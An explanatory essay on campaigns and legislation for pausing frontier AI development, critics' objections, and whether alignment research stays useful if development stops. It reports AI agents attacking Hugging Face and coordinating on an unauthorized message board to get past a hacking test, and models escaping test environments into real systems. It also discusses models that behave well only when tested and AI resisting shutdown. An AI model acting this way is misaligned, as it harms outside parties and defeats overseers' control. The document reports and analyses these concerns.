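# Calling for an immediate pause on AI development, and whether technical alignment research is useful if development should stop

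## What is an immediate pause, and who is asking for one?

An immediate pause on AI development would halt the training of more capable frontier AI now, without waiting for a test result or an accident. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which in 2026 come mostly from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An open letter in March 2023 first drew wide attention to the demand. By autumn 2026, a US senator had put it into a bill, several campaigns were collecting signatures for it or something close to it, and heads of the AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

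Most advocates of a pause fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual work and that its makers might be unable to control. They agree much less about alignment research, the technical work meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. Some think the purpose of a pause is to allow time for this research. Others say the research is pointless or helps the companies they want to stop. Advocates' views of alignment research depend a good deal on which kind of pause they want.

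### How companies make frontier AI

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, often hundreds of billions. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, which predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. The model's abilities emerge as the loss falls rather than being written in by hand, and developers often learn what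 a new model can do only by trying it out.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model tasks, such as writing a program or completing a long job on a computer, and scores its attempts. The score may come from a human judge, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests. Training then makes the behavior that earned high scores more frequent. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out multi-step tasks on its own.

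Anyone who wants to pause training has to say how big a training run is too big, and they usually set the limit as a number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 that recurs in pause proposals. Outsiders can check the number of operations more easily than a model's abilities, because a run of that size requires thousands of specialized chips. But the measure is crude, because as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

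Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, for instance through larger training runs or more efficient algorithms. Alignment researchers might instead look inside a network for the computations behind a lie, or build monitors that catch an agent breaking its rules. The two kinds of research overlap. For example, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human ratings, which also made chatbots good enough to sell.

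Arguments over a pause often refer to evaluations and transparency disclosures. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, which people use to judge its risk. One evaluation might measure whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and another might test whether it evades monitoring when it has the chance. A transparency disclosure is information about models, tests, incidents or plans that a company publishes or gives to outsiders, such as the safety report that often accompanies a new model.

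### From the six-month letter to the Freeze AI walkout

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later Senate bill, reproduces the letter's central passage. The signers asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months", but no leading lab did. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree on one quickly.

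PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands that spring, adopted the GPT-4 threshold and dropped the six-month term. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded, is a separate organization with its own leadership. The fullest statement of the demand is PauseAI's proposal dated 9 October 2024, which was still on its site in May 2026 (PauseAI, 2024). It would halt the training of general AI systems above GPT-4's level "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". A system counts as above that level if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or can be expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Frontier models surpassed GPT-4 long ago, so a halt at that level would now stop companies from training replacements for many of the products they already sell, as well as anything stronger.

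PauseAI would exempt narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately, but does not expect any country or company to hold back for long while rivals continue. It therefore relies mainly on a treaty that all UN member states would sign, with an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, for which the proposal suggests a threshold of a billion parameters. The parameter threshold for the pause itself is a thousand times higher, so many smaller models would need approval even though the pause would not forbid them. To detect secret training runs, the group suggests measures such as tracking chips, inspecting data centers, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. Deployment would need separate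 approval after independent testers had checked for dangerous capabilities, though the group says evaluations alone are not enough.

Alignment research has a place in this plan. The agency would hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research, and training above the line could resume only if its safety "can be guaranteed". But PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case it would never permit such systems. It would also demand democratic control even over a system that researchers had shown to be safe. Its long-term policy would restrict research as well as products, with limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on improving computer hardware, because PauseAI expects the cost of training a dangerous model to keep falling.

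The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on alignment for many years before it turned to advocacy. It wants an international agreement to halt the work that leads towards superintelligence. In practice this means pausing frontier training, since MIRI holds that nobody knows how close the next model would come to superintelligence. ControlAI, a group based in London, lobbies legislators to ban superintelligence itself.

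That narrower aim has had the most prominent support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would keep the ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably. A company could sign the statement and still train its next model if it believed the model would fall short of superintelligence. The statement has broad support partly because it leaves that judgment open.

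Two campaigns in autumn 2026 brought the matter to a larger public. One was Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, promised to deliver it to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Its signers "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". Under the plan behind it, governments would track specialized AI chips, and the United States, China and other major nations would agree on a speed limit on AI development, enforced by an inspectorate. The organizers also back the condition in the superintelligence statement, so their campaign calls for both a slowdown now and a later ban.

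The other campaign, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, asked people to walk out on 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its model was the nuclear freeze movement, which filled New York's Central Park in June 1982. Its partners include the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen. Besides the danger of extinction, the organizers object to lost jobs, stolen work, surveillance and damage to the climate. Successful alignment research would not resolve most of those complaints, because an AI that did exactly what its owner intended could still replace workers.

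Sorted by what would stop, for whom, when and for how long, the demands fall into four kinds.

| Demand | What stops | For whom | Starts | Lasts | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause | Training of more capable frontier AI | All countries in the end; some would begin with one | Now | A fixed minimum, or until an exit condition holds | 2023 letter, PauseAI, PauseAI US, MIRI, Freeze AI |
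| Conditional pause | Training, release or both | Whoever made the commitment | When a stated danger sign appears | Until safeguards are in place | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in their safety policies |
| Ban on superintelligence only | Systems beyond a human-level line | Everyone | Now, but with effect only near the line | Permanently, or until scientists and the public agree | October 2025 statement, ControlAI |
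| Pacing | Nothing; capabilities grow more slowly | Leading countries or companies together | On agreement | Open | Team Human, company heads |

An exit condition is what must be shown or agreed before a pause may end. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Company heads meant pacing in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement.

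Coalitions include organizations from different rows. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March text about keeping humans in charge of AI, is endorsed by PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Signing a shared text like this is weak evidence that an organization wants training to stop now.

The best-known proposals for a conditional pause come from the AI companies themselves. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists their promises. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing new ones, if their abilities outran its safeguards. In 2025, Meta wrote that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", under comparable conditions. In August 2026,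 Sanders told the heads of all three companies in *AI Pause Letter* that the moment had come: "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold." He cited, among other things, a remark by the head of the CIA comparing AI models to digital nuclear weapons. The comparison is striking from an intelligence chief, but it is not an assessment against OpenAI's own definition of "critical". The weak point of every conditional pause is that somebody has to declare that the danger sign has appeared, and a company that promised to pause has reasons to delay doing so.

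### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had ended his letter by threatening to legislate. On 3 September 2026, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, and noted that OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, the same day.

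Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, and its definition of superintelligence had changed since their one-page summary of early September. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Existing models arguably fit that description already. The text of 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

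The pause would be temporary and separate from the permanent ban on superintelligence. It would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, start at once, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, no company could develop or sell advanced AI without a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty".

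The bill combines two rows of the table, an immediate pause within one country and a ban on superintelligence, and it directs the government to seek the ban abroad by treaty. The pause could end as soon as an agency had hired its staff and written its rules, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. PauseAI, by contrast, would wait for researchers to make powerful AI safe, even if that never happened. Under the bill, the question of alignment would come back at the licensing stage, when companies would need evidence to put before the department, and alignment research and evaluations are the obvious sources.

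It is less clear how much the bill would forbid after the pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan, working from the official section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. The difference matters because researchers have already found current models deceiving people in tests, so a flat ban on the capacity to deceive would cover products now on sale. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he praised medical breakthroughs.

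Some people inside the industry support a ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who, speaking for himself, said a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future". Other safety advocates were more cautious, including Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". His group had endorsed the Pro-Human declaration six months earlier, and he had also called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between President Trump and President Xi. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Trump opposes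 the whole approach because he thinks whoever wins the AI race wins outright.

The bill had no number on the day it was unveiled, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Like every bill of the 119th Congress, it lapses in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. It is easy to confuse with an earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, which he introduced in March. That bill would limit the supply of computing power by prohibiting the construction of new AI data centers, but companies could still train any models their existing machines could handle.

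### What the polls measure

Advocates often point to public support, and polls do show wide unease. The most careful recent poll is from the Associated Press and the research center NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) lists the other answers as "about right", chosen by 27%, and "too slow", chosen by 8%. None of the answers mentions a halt, so "too fast" would cover people who want slower development or just better rules as well as people who want every large training run to stop immediately. A CBS News poll from the same month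 did separate slowing from stopping, and the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, came closer to asking about the demand itself. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters whether they would support temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligent programs. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68% were in favor and 25% against, with 63% of Republicans in favor. Because the question joins two policies, we can't tell how many people want the pause and how many only want the ban. The firm also published its results two weeks before the bill, so respondents were judging a description. The Republican figure calls for caution too, since it is nine points higher than the share of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll who thought AI was moving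 too fast at all. Likely voters differ from all adults, but part of the gap probably comes from the wording, because a temporary pause until guardrails exist is easy to agree to.

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, tested how much the answer depends on the alternative offered. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), it put forced choices to 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. *The AI Safety Majority*, also from the institute, reports that respondents chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban or no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. The second result resembles the Data for Progress figure, and the first suggests that much of that support would move to regulation if the question offered it. The interviews took place before the AI incidents of July and the public resignation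 of an Anthropic researcher in September, so the 21% may be out of date. Data for Progress ran its poll either after the resignation had begun to make news or just before, but it offered no third option.

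## Why do advocates want to stop now, and what do critics answer?

People who want to stop AI development now usually argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, that it may arrive within a few years, that a failure could be irreversible, and that anyone who waits for proof of the danger may get it too late to act.

Developers train AI models by rewarding behavior that scores well, but they cannot yet look inside a model and identify its aims with any confidence. A model that learned the intended aims can look the same in a test as one that behaves well only while it is being tested. Mistaking one for the other is usually survivable with today's models, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that with superintelligence it would almost certainly kill everyone. Other advocates put the risk much lower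 but still want a halt, because they think nobody may impose even a one-in-ten chance of extinction on the whole species.

Advocates take their dates largely from AI companies. According to Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman has described superintelligence as "a few thousand days" away, or roughly 2032, and Amodei told the White House in March 2025 to expect "powerful AI" as early as late 2026. Company heads have commercial reasons to promise fast progress, so these forecasts are weak evidence on their own. But the argument doesn't depend on either date, because governments would probably take years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections. A fair chance of superintelligence in the early 2030s is therefore reason enough to begin.

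Soares has compared the problem to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. A system that could outthink its makers might also keep them from correcting it or switching it off. Advocates of an immediate pause therefore distrust a conditional one, which depends on a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger. There is no guarantee that such an incident will come first. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed that governments should probably have slowed the race earlier, and that it would be useful to do so now.

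Someone could accept these premises and still oppose a pause. The premises show that the present course is dangerous, but advocates also have to show that a pause would hold, and that the extra time would reduce the danger enough to outweigh the pause's drawbacks. Most critics dispute that last claim.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Coxon resignation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The attack at first seemed to be the work of one or two agents, but an outside investigation by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 had attacked the company directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board as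 they tried to work out how to get past a common test of hacking ability. OpenAI said METR's figure was accurate.

About a week after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

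The incident is good evidence that a leading developer could not keep its agents within bounds, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were pursuing a test result and people could stop them and reconstruct what they had done. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". More capable agents might leave less evidence for investigators to find.

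On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood them and raced anyway, believing that no rival would be as careful. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake.

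Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time senior people who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said that the company was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

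Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment that nobody can check against past cases. His statement about the missing plan deserves more weight because he runs the work. It supports the claim that nobody can yet make superintelligence safe, but he did not conclude that Anthropic should stop, and he said he believed the company was trying its best. In a longer essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he describes most current models as pretty well aligned and explains why he still worries about later ones.

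Some critics dismissed the warnings as marketing, meant to raise the companies' valuations and bring in regulation that would favor the largest firms. Coxon, for his own part, answered that he had left before any of his equity vested, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says was only two months away. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained instead that the post, which had drawn more than 150 million views, was another warning that left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon did suggest a remedy, though a narrower one than the campaigns want. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he proposed that OpenAI and Anthropic first agree on limits to AI systems improving themselves, with wider international agreements to follow.

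The companies' behavior that summer gave campaigners another argument, that a company can end a voluntary pause as soon as it is satisfied. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, two days after METR's findings came out, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

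### Unused hardware

Critics of a pause have warned since 2023 that it could make AI progress more sudden. If a pause stops large training runs but not chip development, chips keep getting cheaper and faster while developers aren't allowed to train bigger models on them. This unused potential is called a hardware overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use years of chip improvements at once, and society gets a much stronger system without any experience of the ones in between.

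The size of the overhang depends mostly on the length of the pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. If that rate continued, a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much computing power after a one-year pause, 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Companies could also stockpile chips during the pause, which would make the overhang larger.

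The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI risk, now lists a buildup of chips among the ways a pause could backfire. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he adds that better algorithms could accumulate too. In an extreme case, he writes, a pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

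Advocates can reply that a pause should restrict hardware too. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms, and PauseAI's long-term plan would limit improvements in hardware. Governments could also end the pause gradually, raising the permitted size of training runs in steps so that developers could not use the whole backlog at once. This would make the jump smaller but not remove it, because the permitted hardware would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. It is also much harder to win political support for limits on chips, since the same kinds of chip run video games and scientific simulations.

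The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause that covers only training and ends abruptly. It is weak against the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for, because at that rate of improvement chips would be only about 15% better value by the end. Advocates who want a pause to last until researchers solve alignment can't answer that the pause would be short, so they have to defend the much wider controls.

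### Moving abroad or underground

A pause in only a few countries might also shift AI development elsewhere. Researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to join laboratories abroad, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the agreement could invest heavily while their rivals paused. Secret projects inside the pausing countries could rent computing power overseas. Bostrom adds that governments might exempt national security, which would move AI work from companies into the military, with less transparency and perhaps less competent alignment research.

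Advocates reply that frontier AI is unusually easy to locate because training it takes so many chips and so much electricity that only a few companies can do it. Irving thinks an agreement among fewer than ten people, including the company heads and the leaders of a couple of countries, might be enough to slow development. "None of the lab CEOs want to hear that argument," he told Reed.

Even if everyone he counts agreed to stop, some might not keep their word. In June 2026, Anthropic called for an internationally coordinated slowdown and compared the task to nuclear arms control. But the company warned that AI training may be harder to detect than a physical weapons program, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* reports. Chips already in ordinary data centers can train a forbidden model one month and serve customers the next, so inspectors would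 need to know what the machines were computing. Inspection would get harder as algorithms improve and a given ability takes less hardware.

The risk of relocation is therefore a stronger objection to a pause in one country than to a treaty. A treaty that stopped most frontier training could still slow development even if some people cheated, because a hidden project would have fewer chips and researchers than today's open ones. It is harder to say whether a slower project run by someone willing to cheat would be safer than a faster one at a company with a safety team. Advocates who think that no existing safety team could control superintelligence believe it would be.

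### Rivalry with China

In American politics, the relocation argument is mostly about China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was important to stay ahead. In a post on 6 December, Amodei, who had called for a slower pace in September, opposed an American pause that did not include China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as rating the chance of China joining "very low" but adding that "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would also want the freeze to be verifiable.

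Chinese advisers had given him little encouragement. At a forum in Hong Kong four days earlier, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "Development is paramount" and that regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) presents the remarks as a direct rejection of the calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that some Chinese experts believe Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. The views of advisers and a state newspaper don't establish what the Chinese government would accept in a negotiation, but they make a quick treaty seem less likely.

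Advocates mainly reply that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a version of this point, writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" if you take the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that industry leaders want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

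If both countries believed this, each would prefer a joint halt to winning the race. Each would stop if it were confident that the other had stopped, and inspections could provide that confidence. But a government that thinks it can control superintelligence will still want to win, and will be tempted to cheat. The case for an agreement therefore depends on persuading Beijing and Washington of the danger, and on inspections good enough that neither has to trust the other.

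It doesn't follow that the United States should stop alone. An uncontrollable system built in China would kill Americans too, so a lone American pause would remove only part of the danger. In practice, it would last only until a competitor caught up, and Bostrom estimates that the current leader, whoever that is, is only a few months ahead. He sees more promise in a limited deal if American and Chinese projects are level when dangerous systems come within reach. Both sides would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centers were idle. This is close to the treaty PauseAI wants, though the pause would be much shorter and come later.

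### The cost of delay

Bostrom's main argument is that a pause would postpone the benefits of superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from aging and disease that superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

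His simplest model considers the interests of people now alive and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, and that with it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how many years success would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33%.

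A more realistic model lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom writes m₀ for the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ for the rate after success (1/1,400), p₀ for the risk of catastrophe at the start and r for the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The wait that gives the longest average life is then

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and with 50% it is a little over nine years. In both cases people would launch when the risk of extinction had fallen to about 19%. If safety work removed only 1% of the risk a year, they would launch at 69%, because waiting would cost more lives than it saved.

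However, the formula overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses an annual death rate of 1/40, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. The actual figure is 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people are well short of old age. At the actual rate, with safety work still removing a tenth of the risk each year, the launch point drops from 19% to about 6%. Someone who shared Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would then have reason to wait a few years, even counting only people now alive.

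Bostrom's other versions add discounting of the future, risk aversion and better quality of life, and most still favor modest delays. He advises moving quickly until the capability exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, partly because he expects safety researchers to learn most from the finished system. He also worries that people who saw no benefit from an early pause would refuse a later one, and that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban.

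In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the models leave out future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct, and are built on the assumption that people care mainly about their own long and pleasant lives. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom doesn't raise.

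Bostrom concedes part of this. Replying to comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. A footnote in the paper also allows the risk figure to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model would approve of killing 96% of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years of life, which hardly anyone would accept.

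People who worry about delay can still support a pause if it reduces the risk enough. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* favors faster development, but it would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. It would not accept a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point. About 62 million people die each year, or three quarters of 1% of humanity. Counting lives alone, a one-year pause would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than three quarters of a percentage point. This assumes that a successful superintelligence would immediately prevent all those deaths, which is a generous assumption in favor of speed.

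The dispute then depends on how much safer a year of pause would make AI, which nobody has measured. The same writer expects very little benefit, and argues that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. That history is accurate, but the early failures killed passengers and patients and left engineers alive to learn from them. Advocates of a pause expect that a failure with superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

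### Regulation instead of a pause

Many critics accept that AI needs rules but think a halt is the wrong one. Regulators could address dangers people can already see, without stopping useful work, by requiring safety tests, holding developers liable for harm, or forbidding particular uses. Voters seem to prefer this option, which beat a ban by three to one in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause could produce worse regulation, with companies meeting formal requirements without reducing risks. If the campaign failed and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to warnings about AI.

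Ordinary regulation is difficult too. Bostrom thinks a law allowing superintelligence only once it met safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that legislators would struggle to write precise enough criteria. Enforcement would also need cooperation from companies that have a lot to lose. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) criticized Anthropic's June proposal, calling a new institution unlikely if it required firms to share data and possibly give up competitive advantages. A strict licensing agency would face the same resistance.

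Advocates of a pause consider Hubinger's concession decisive. Aviation regulators can certify an aircraft because engineers know what makes one safe, but nobody can yet write an equivalent standard for superintelligence. A regulator would therefore have to either approve systems on inadequate evidence or refuse them all. Requiring developers to prove their systems safe before training them would amount to a pause until somebody could do so. If training could instead continue until the regulator proved a danger, the present race would go on much as it does now.

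## If AI development should stop, does it follow that alignment research is pointless?

When Hubinger conceded that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, he gave advocates a reason to demand a halt. Some of them draw a second conclusion from the same fact, that people should stop working on alignment as well. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Companies should stop developing more capable frontier AI.
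2. Alignment research is worth doing only if it makes superintelligence safer by the time somebody builds it.
3. Alignment research won't do that.
4. So alignment research is pointless, and the people doing it should do something else.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, and someone could accept both while wanting AI companies to speed up, or reject both while wanting a halt. So believing that development should stop is not in itself a reason to think badly of alignment research. That reason has to come from premise 3, which advocates support in different ways. A ban might leave nothing to align, researchers might have too little time, or the problem might have no solution. Many advocates make only the more modest claim that a spare dollar or year of work does more good in advocacy than in alignment research. Premise 2 is doubtful too, because research that fails to make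 superintelligence safe can still show people how dangerous it would be.

### If nobody builds it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who helped found the field of AI safety, wants superintelligence never to be built. "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban," he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) in September. He would still let companies build narrow systems, such as a model that only folds proteins. When the host asked whether humanity could stop there, he replied, "Not doing things is very easy." If humanity does stop there, nobody will need to align a superintelligence.

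A ban on AI development works only if every capable company and government refrains for good. One company can refrain by itself, but Yampolskiy accepted in the same interview that it would lose its place to others. Development may therefore continue even if it should stop, and alignment research can still be useful in that case, just as seat belts are useful even though nobody should drive drunk.

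The chance of a lasting halt is hard to estimate, but few people who have studied it think one is nearly certain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of rival superpowers to examine when self-interest would lead them to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. That depends on how capable each side is, how much the winner of a race would gain, and how uncertain everyone is. In the model, a moratorium can serve a country's own interests. The room for one "currently appears limited", though there are signs of a shift.

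Most pauses, including the one PauseAI proposes, could end one day, and somebody might then build the forbidden systems. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a halt that could last years, decades or centuries, and suggest it may be the only way to gain enough time to solve the critical safety problems. They see making time for this research as a large part of the halt's purpose.

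Alek Westover takes a different view in an essay weighing a pause against alignment work. He expects a ban on large amounts of computing power to cripple alignment researchers who need to run experiments. He accepts this because "the point of a pause is not to buy time for alignment research"; he wants the time for governments to coordinate. But in the good future he describes, a single cautious organization works under clear limits and builds superintelligence only if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% or less. Reducing the risk to that level and checking whether the reduction succeeded are both alignment research. He also wants "desperate alignment efforts" ready in case coordination fails.

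### Too little time

Michael Dickens, who writes about where charitable donations do the most good, thinks researchers probably won't solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) expects that if they do, it will be by luck. He contrasts AI companies with the Apollo program, whose engineers ran many simulations and planned for remote possibilities. He says capabilities get more than 100 times as much investment as safety. Every leading company that has an alignment plan intends to use AI to do the aligning, which he takes as an admission that humans couldn't do it in time. In reply to a reader's question, he guessed an 80% chance of human extinction if someone developed superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

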